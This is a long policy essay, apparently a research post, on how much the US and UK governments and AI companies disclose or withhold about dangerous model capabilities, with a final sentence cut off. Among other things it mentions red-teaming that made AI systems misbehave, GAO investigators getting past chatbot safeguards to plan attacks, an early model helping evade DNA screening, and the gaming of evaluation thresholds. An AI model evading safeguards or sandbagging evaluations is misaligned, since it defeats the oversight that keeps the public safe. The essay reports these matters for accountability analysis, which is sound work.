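The administration has said little publicly about the pause at CAISI. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not explain why the reports had to stop. The White House said it had finished the order's framework by the 1 August deadline, but in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

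Officials have given fuller reasons for withholding the government's framework for reviewing models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent on 30 October in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The office wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "cause grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of the customer lists behind its choice of trusted partners, and the legal privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. These privileges exist so that officials can speak frankly, and they would apply equally to documents unrelated to national security.

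In August the administration had been more casual. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the executive order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Commentators outside the administration have offered more specific arguments. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is otherwise fairly critical, accepts that detailed tests of offensive hacking could give attackers a "roadmap". An adversary who had the test questions could find the ones its own model failed and train it until it passed. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, since a realistic hacking test consists largely of targets and ways to break into them.

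The same argument is weaker for the threshold. "Eighty per cent on the NSA's test" means nothing to an adversary who has not seen the test. A threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, describes something that attackers already want. Developers already publish such thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks specify when a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards.

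A better reason to hide a threshold is that developers might game it by training a model to score just below it and so escape the review. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. But the emissions limits stayed public after the scandal, and European regulators began testing cars on the road, where cheating is harder. Hiding the American threshold may also fail to stop gaming, because the government can share it with AI developers "as appropriate", according to Axios. Secrecy may therefore keep the threshold only from the outsiders who might catch a company gaming it.

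Some people want secrecy more for advantage than for safety. According to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), one US official said early access was partly meant to let intelligence agencies study and exploit new tools before Russia and China knew of them. A Semafor columnist likewise thinks the review is really meant to give the government a head start, which would help with both attack and defence and which any government would want to keep private.

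This argument applies to test results as well as methods, and sometimes to the fact that a test took place. But it weakens with time. If Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of the lead is right, the government has a reason to delay publication by only a few months. The argument also conflicts with the argument from safety, because an agency that hopes to exploit a flaw has a motive not to tell the people who could fix it.

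### What secrecy costs

Defenders need to know what they are defending against. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, urges organisations to patch the main vulnerabilities that frontier models reveal before an adversary can exploit them, and urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. None of this requires full disclosure. The maker of a program needs to be told about the flaw, which can be done privately, and a hospital needs a rough idea of what attackers can now do. Neither needs a working attack, so the case for giving defenders the results is stronger than the case for giving them the method.

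Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the pause at CAISI in a letter of 26 June 2026. He addressed it to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Journal had named Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. Budd argued that open findings benefit customers, future researchers and the research field as a whole. He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products.

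In his letter, Budd asked for limited openness. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", wanted the agency and CAISI to work together, and asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". His request covers test results and probably some of the science behind the tests, but not the threshold or the criteria.

His example is also an easy one, because publishing a report that a Chinese model has security holes does the United States very little harm. Publishing a report that an American model is good at breaking into banks might do some. If the government published only the first kind of report, the public record would be one-sided, as it is when a company publishes only its alarming scores.

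Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. This is part of the objection to having the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it. If the agency's test leaves out an important skill, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, a model that is excellent at this and mediocre at everything else will get a low score. The director will then decide that the order does not cover it, and nothing in the score will reveal that the test was flawed. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the arrangement weakens the framework's credibility because nobody outside it has both the expertise and the position to catch errors.

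Outsiders do find faults in tests when they can see how the tests work. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argued that evaluators were concentrating on what models can do, when the real risk also depends on whether attackers adopt them and how much damage they could then cause. The NSA may have already thought of this, but outsiders can't check.

The administration's partial answer is to have various officials take part in the review, not just a single agency, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). More reviewers should catch more mistakes, but these all work for the same administration, and a second office is a useful check only if its staff are free to disagree with the first. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the renamed CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House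 office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The method can be wrong as easily as the threshold, so the argument from error applies to everything that officials withhold. It justifies independent review but does not by itself justify publication, because the reviewers could work under security clearances, as the federation proposes.

The argument from favouritism does call for publication. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's Allen (2026) writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group wants frontier models to be rigorously tested, but it objects to relying on the administration's good faith because, it says, the administration has played companies off against each other and retaliated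 against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. In its lawsuit, the group calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

The administration can reply that participation is voluntary, since the order states that it creates no licensing or permit system. Campus Technology doubts that it would be voluntary in practice, because a company that depends on the government for sales, research funding or export approval may not feel free to refuse.

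The largest companies have had more say than anyone else outside government. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They reportedly asked the government not to interfere with their A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, and the White House agreed. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent when officials previewed the finished document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

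Open-source companies may have been left out for the innocent reason that the framework reportedly does not apply to open models. That would not explain why small companies with closed models were also left out.

There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favour anyone, but there is hardly any public evidence of how they have used it at all. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a discouraging earlier case, attributing the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, apparently with little effect on the decision. If there had been published criteria, outsiders could at least have compared the decision with them.

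### Why a secret method does not require secret rules

The reason for hiding a dangerous method is that anyone who reads it can use it. This reason does not apply to the rules for deciding when to restrict a model. If a developer announces that it will restrict any model that doubles an amateur's chance of making a weapon, the announcement does not help anyone make one. Hiding such a rule therefore requires a separate argument beyond the danger of the subject. Governments publish licensing rules for nuclear reactors, for example, even though nuclear engineering is also a dangerous subject.

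The best reply is that published rules can reveal capabilities. Suppose a government announces that it will delay a model's release only if the model can break into power stations unaided, and then delays one. Anyone who knows the rule can infer what that model can do, even though the test result is secret, and spies learn which company's computers are worth breaking into. A very specific rule could also reveal what the government knows. If the criteria include an obscure type of attack, its agencies presumably have some reason to think the attack works.

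This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on how the rule is written. Under a precautionary rule like the one OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2025, a restriction does not prove that the model has the capability. A rule that refers to "serious help with attacks on critical infrastructure" reveals much less than one that names the equipment. In some cases, such as Mythos, the developer has already announced the capability.

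Many of the rules also settle matters unrelated to capabilities, such as who makes the decision, how long it may take, whether a developer can appeal and what makes a company eligible to be a trusted partner. An adversary learns almost nothing from a rule that hospitals and electricity companies qualify for early access. The names of the chosen partners are more sensitive, because a thief might find it easier to steal an unreleased model from one of them than from the developer. The government's point about confidential customer lists is a fair reason to withhold those names, but the Federation of American Scientists asks instead for public criteria based on what an organisation does.

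Several critics favor a middle position, publishing conclusions and criteria but keeping methods secret. Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, took roughly this position in a letter of 3 August 2026. Campus Technology reports that they asked for a public framework and for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their questions were all about criteria: how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones.

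British practice suggests that publishing conclusions is workable. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found.

The middle view has two weaknesses. First, publishing a conclusion without its method still hides the evidence, so it helps people who already trust the tester more than people who do not. Second, the officials who decide what goes into the classified annex are more likely to be punished for releasing too much than for withholding too much, so the annex will tend to grow.

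The case for secrecy is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. It is strong for methods and test questions. For results it is moderate, and stronger in biology than in computer security, where delaying publication would often be enough. Very specific thresholds may need protection, but general ones do not. The case for hiding who decides, what procedure they follow and what right of appeal exists is very weak. The American framework covers several of these procedural matters, but officials withheld the whole document. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), about a week after the senators' 30-day deadline.

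## How much governments withhold

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It posts its reports on NIST's website, so anyone can compare the number of evaluations with the number of reports.

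### Six reports, all on Chinese models

NIST's website has six CAISI reports on particular models, three from before the May announcement and three from after. The date of the last report, on GLM-5.3, comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Date of CAISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | 30 September 2025 |
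| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Tested in November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026, jointly with the UK |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 17 September 2026 |

All six reports are about Chinese models. Three reports from more than 40 evaluations is a share of at most 7.5%, but the true share depends on what CAISI counted. The first DeepSeek report covered several models, and counting each one separately would raise the share somewhat. Including the centre's earlier years as the US AI Safety Institute would also raise it. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. With those two, the share is at most 12.5%.

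The published share may also be lower. The May notice gives the total while describing CAISI's agreements with American developers, and refers to the tests as "such evaluations". CAISI needed no agreement to test the Chinese models, because anyone can download them. If the 40 include only tests run under the agreements, the Chinese reports don't count, and at most two in 40 (5%) became public. Whichever way the tests are counted, CAISI seems to have published no full report on an American model since it took that name in June 2025.

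This doesn't mean that 90% of the danger is hidden. An evaluation can be a quick check of one version of a model, developers may have submitted several versions of the same product, and some of the unpublished results were presumably reassuring or unremarkable. May's total also seems to be the latest one made public, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio for the second half of 2026.

### American scores in reports about Chinese models

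The public record on American models is better than it appears from the table, because CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones and publishes both sets of scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI awards points for each stage of the attack, from crashing the program to taking full control.

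GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. An official American measurement of Mythos's hacking ability was therefore publicly available in July 2026, in an appendix to a report about a different model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint British and American report, includes a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, the best American models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

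This second report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the first. The setup may have differed slightly, and no important conclusion depends on the gap, but outsiders can ask about such discrepancies only when they have both scores.

CAISI publishes much less about biology. The GLM-5.2 report describes how often each model answered a private set of sensitive biological questions and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI states that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so it measures the safeguard and provides no information about uplift. A model that confidently gave wrong answers would look worse than one that refused, even if its answers were useless to an attacker.

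The report has no equivalent test for chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed centre leads the government's unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre may have withheld biological and chemical results, or it may have done little testing in those fields. By early December 2026, NIST was asking for comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance on evaluating uplift. The public can therefore read the centre's proposed guidance on measuring uplift, but not its own findings.

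### What changed between May and November 2026

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, which leaves open how much of it happens. The amount affects the count of withheld results, because staff cannot publish a classified result until someone declassifies it.

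The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Nobody had ever required CAISI to publish, and it was publishing little about American models well before anyone told it to stay silent.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and its full text is public in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The classified tests are to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency before deciding which models are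 covered. Developers can ask for a ruling on a model they are still building. Developers who volunteer give the government up to 30 days' early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Gizmodo.

The order's testing process produces results only about hacking. If an official alludes to classified evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons, that evidence must have come from another source, and the order is no reason to think it exists.

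The Congressional Research Service points out two weaknesses that relate to secrecy. Developers may decline to take part, and the government would then have no secret results about their models from this process. Also, if agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, they create a target for spies.

The following week the Wall Street Journal reported the pause in CAISI's publications. According to Gizmodo's summary, CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the exact wording of the instruction, which matters a good deal, is unknown.

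The table above is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. CAISI published three model reports in the eight months before the instruction and three more in the hundred or so days after it, so the November report in ABC News that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. Either the instruction covered only American models or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. Because CAISI hadn't been publishing full reports on American models, the instruction left almost no visible gap in the record. It may mainly have stopped reports that outsiders didn't know were planned. However, NIST's list shows no new model report between 17 September and early December, so the pause may also have become stricter.

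### Seven unpublished pages

In early August, the White House would not disclose what was in its finished voluntary AI framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued in federal court in Washington. The first records it obtained were the 132 heavily redacted pages from the White House science office. Marcus found little in them beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, who runs that office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer.

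In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four things, listed in Bot Mutiny: the text of the framework, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE (the government's clearinghouse for software flaws), and records showing the legal authority for all this. The Information describes an agreement with the administration that month. But on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for itself and three other agencies, refused everything. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not separate out any part of them for release.

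Sixty pages is not much. The lawsuit also forced the government to provide an index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. According to Bot Mutiny, the framework that the senators, the nonprofit and more than 25 organisations had asked to read is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. That is enough room for rules about who does what and when, but not for much technical detail about breaking into computers. Another seven-page record is a draft of the executive order from 24 May. The index does not cover the NSA's tests, which the group that sued had not asked for, so the amount of secret material about testing could be far larger.

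The index also raises a question about classification. In August the White House described the framework as unclassified. In October the government withheld it under three exemptions, including Exemption 1, which covers properly classified material. (The other two, 3 and 5, cover information that another law protects and privileged internal discussion.) Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but the Obama-era order on classification then requires a senior official to take part and to consider each document separately. They may have done so here, or they may have decided that a few passages reveal something classified. An outsider can't tell which. If officials did classify the framework after August, it is not obvious what made it dangerous by October.

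By November, the centre that used to publish the reports was poorly placed to resume publishing them. ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

### Nuclear tests

No results from tests of AI models on nuclear weapons appear to be public. Neither the nuclear weapons agency NNSA nor Anthropic has published what the agency's testers got from Claude. The rules on Restricted Data forbid them to publish anything serious. If the testers got only trivial answers, they could in principle say so, but even saying that the model got a particular design question wrong might help someone work out the right answer.

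Anthropic receives only the list of warning signs, which it used to build a filter, and the public receives the filter's test scores. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the filter missed 5.2% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Anthropic puts the filter's overall accuracy in preliminary tests at 96%.

The two sets of figures are consistent if about three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, since missing 5.2% of those would give an overall error of about 4%. In real use, by contrast, almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or someone curious after watching a film, so the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how often the filter flags harmless conversations. If the test included 100 harmless conversations and the filter classified all of them correctly, its true error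 rate on such conversations could still be up to about 3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms in every 100,000. Anthropic says that early data from real use suggest the filter works well.

The scores also can't show whether Heidy Khlaaf is right to object that there may be nothing for the filter to catch. They measure how well a program sorts questions, regardless of how the model would have replied, so a filter could score perfectly even if the model had nothing dangerous to reveal.

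Much less is public about tests of other companies' models. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Even if they all did, outsiders would learn how well the filters worked but not how much risk the models would pose without them.

### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its own results for named American models, which CAISI has mostly avoided doing. It reported on Mythos Preview in the spring and then on GPT-5.5. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute used 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with longer simulated attacks. It ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested, and only one earlier model had completed one of those simulations.

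AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

These publications weaken the explanation that the American government withholds hacking test scores because they are too dangerous to publish. Such scores would be just as dangerous if the British government published them, and Britain shares a great deal of intelligence with the United States. CAISI also put its name to the joint report on Kimi K3, which includes American scores. The better explanation for cyber results is that the two governments made different choices about similar information. This explanation doesn't extend to biology, because the British reports described here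 are all about hacking.

Money may account for part of the difference. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. Writing a report that can withstand hostile scrutiny takes staff time, and a small office with several unreleased models waiting may leave the write-up until last. The British institute may also withhold results. Outsiders don't know how many unpublished tests it has run, so they can't calculate a British ratio to compare with the American one.

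There is too little public information to begin counting the findings that China's government withholds. There seems to be no detailed public account of whether its agencies test models for weapons-relevant skills, or of what they have found. China also does not belong to the international network of government testing bodies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

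Chinese companies have said a little about their own testing. Z.ai held back the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it finished safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names some of the outsiders who helped test it, including researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech. Together they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk.

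That is a company and its partners publicising a product, not a government reporting a danger. It shows that skilled evaluators in China have tested these models. The state probably has some access to what they learned, but the public evidence supports only a guess about this. Some of the most detailed public measurements of how dangerous Chinese models are come from American and British testers, who have their own reasons to be interested.

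### Secrecy for reasons other than danger

NIST provides the clearest example of a government withholding AI findings for an ordinary political reason. WIRED reported in August 2025 on a red-teaming exercise that NIST had helped run in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Over two days, researchers attacked several AI systems, including one built on Meta's Llama model, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST never published the resulting report.

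People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was one of several NIST documents on AI that went unpublished for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. No one seems to have suggested that the findings were too dangerous to release. They would mostly have helped companies test their own products, and the administration later called for similar exercises in its AI plan of July 2025. The sources were anonymous, and officials can have mixed motives that they don't fully explain to colleagues. Still, if the account is right, an outsider who took the missing report as a sign of something alarming would have been wrong.

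Rivalry inside the administration over who should review models could explain the 2026 instruction to CAISI at least as well as fear of cyberattacks could. The centre's other duties also shape what it publishes. NIST has CAISI assess "the state of international SI competition" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI) and look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking accordingly graphs each model's "CCP alignment score", which refers to the Chinese Communist Party. The centre also published its conclusion that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in accuracy, security and cost. These findings may well be accurate, but an American trade official would also welcome their publication.

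The subject of a finding is a poor guide to whether the government will release it. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a finding on a very alarming subject, the use of AI to plan terrorist attacks. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans. The GAO answers to Congress, so a White House instruction to a Commerce Department office would not have applied to it.

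The finding names four products, at least three of them the flagships of rival American companies, and it was public while the administration was still refusing to release seven pages of procedure. Knowing that the safeguards failed gives outsiders a reason to press the companies for better ones without telling a would-be attacker how to get past them. The finding is less informative as a measure of danger, because "viable" is a judgement and the headline result does not show whether the same investigators could have written equally good plans in an afternoon with a search engine.

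## How much companies withhold

AI companies publish far more than the American government does about how their models might help people make weapons. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model along with more than 200 pages of test results, about 16 of them on biological and chemical weapons.

A company usually publishes such results in a system card when it releases the model. It sets its thresholds in a separate safety framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on all its models together, including some unreleased ones.

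### Inside two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company offers in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and computer security, while only vetted users get Mythos, which has fewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed on 17 November, covers two models. OpenAI rated both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

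| Risk | Developer | Result | Test method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Anthropic | Published, with scores | Summarised; some test material withheld | Published in words |
| Chemical | Anthropic | Summarised as experts' ratings | Summarised | Same as for biology |
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI | Published as a rating, with sections on the tests | Summarised | Published in words |
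| Nuclear | Both | No section | No section | No section |
| Cyber | Anthropic | Published, with scores | Summarised; ExploitBench is public | None in the card's summary |
| Cyber | OpenAI | Published as a rating, with sections on the tests | Summarised | Published in words |

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

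The scores behind this judgement are public. On two long virology assignments, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that could get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to stop using the DNA test and doubts that it measures anything real, because the grading can pass a design that would not work in a laboratory.

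None of these scores is enough to determine whether a model has reached CB-2. To judge this, Anthropic relied heavily on specialists who developed attack scenarios with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that only someone with expertise would catch.

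Someone who read all 16 pages still would not know what result would have changed the company's mind. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' plans without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Mowshowitz agreed that the new model fell short of CB-2 but wanted "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Perhaps there is no such number, and Anthropic's staff weigh the evidence each time. In that case the company is hiding nothing, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

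Two of Anthropic's biology tests use unpublished genetic sequences, not because the sequences are dangerous but so that the model cannot have seen the answers in training.

The card contains much less on chemical weapons, and all its automated weapons tests are about biology. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. Ratings that far apart are weak evidence about the level of risk.

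Neither company's card has a section on nuclear capabilities. The law on Restricted Data could explain this, or the companies may have done little nuclear testing of their own, beyond Anthropic's work with the NNSA.

OpenAI has published both its threshold for hacking ability and the fact that a model crossed it. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that OpenAI's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

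These publications are evidence that companies don't always hide their most alarming findings. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it was much less sure than with earlier models that this one fell short of CB-2. Companies sometimes publish findings from real use as well as from tests. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Outsiders cannot check this claim as they might a test score, because the evidence is in private conversations.

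### What Anthropic removes from its risk reports

Anthropic said it redacted some passages from its risk report on Mythos Preview because they would increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires the company to weigh the public's interest against its own. Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal "Stress-Testing Team". The evaluation group METR has also read passages that Anthropic cut from a public report. It read five such passages for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

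In another report, Anthropic removed both the title and text of an appendix. The contents list has only "[Appendix redacted]", between entries on protection levels and the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters). The appendix's position suggests that it is about security, but that is a guess.

The most recent report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August. It draws on internal measurements of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic describes many of these measurements as sensitive and left them out of the public version. Competitors would presumably like to see them, so Anthropic likely withheld at least some for commercial reasons.

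The same report disclosed an embarrassing gap in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. The company uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone build such a weapon, and first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from that month until April 2026. Most news coverage led instead with the risk that models might pursue aims of their own, which Anthropic now rated "low", up from "very low".

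Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the discovery led to a "quiet retroactive downgrade" in the assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders who had relied on the earlier assessment were misinformed, even though the company had not deliberately hidden anything. Full access to its files at the time might not have helped them much, because its own staff did not know the protection was missing.

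Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to choose to reveal them all. He found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot test that presumption from the public version.

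### Models that only employees can use

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, but their employees may have been using the model for some time by then, and may also use models that the company never releases. These internal models matter for weapons risk because they can be more capable than any model on sale and may lack the public versions' safeguards.

Anthropic's August report described an unreleased model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and that staff used the model heavily, including for coding. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". The public knows little about the others beyond the fact that they exist.

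The timing of the reports adds to the delay. The August report covered February to 15 July, so the public learned about Model 2 at least a month after staff had it. If Anthropic keeps to a similar schedule, a model that staff began using on 16 July could go unreported for more than half a year, unless the company mentions it elsewhere.

OpenAI gave earlier notice about Astra, announcing before the model's release that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It said it was sharing this for transparency. Astra came out on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how OpenAI had tightened its internal controls. The company encrypted copies of the model and monitored all the model's tool use, with alerts to people who could stop the work. It also paused any internal work that did not yet meet the new rules, which suggests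 that staff had been running Astra-class models under weaker ones.

Outside testers sometimes see a model before the public does. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the testers got access. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, so the public could use the model for 15 days before reading them.

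SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards, and saw no sudden jump in biological ability. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers that normally screen conversations, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Every version with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

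SecureBio published only after OpenAI had fixed the problem, as is usual with software flaws. The publication identifies a weakness that attackers can no longer use and gives outsiders evidence that the testing led to a change.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what companies should reveal about models in internal use. They include models that the public can also use, as long as employees rely on them for work that shapes the company's AI research or infrastructure. Their questions cover four areas:

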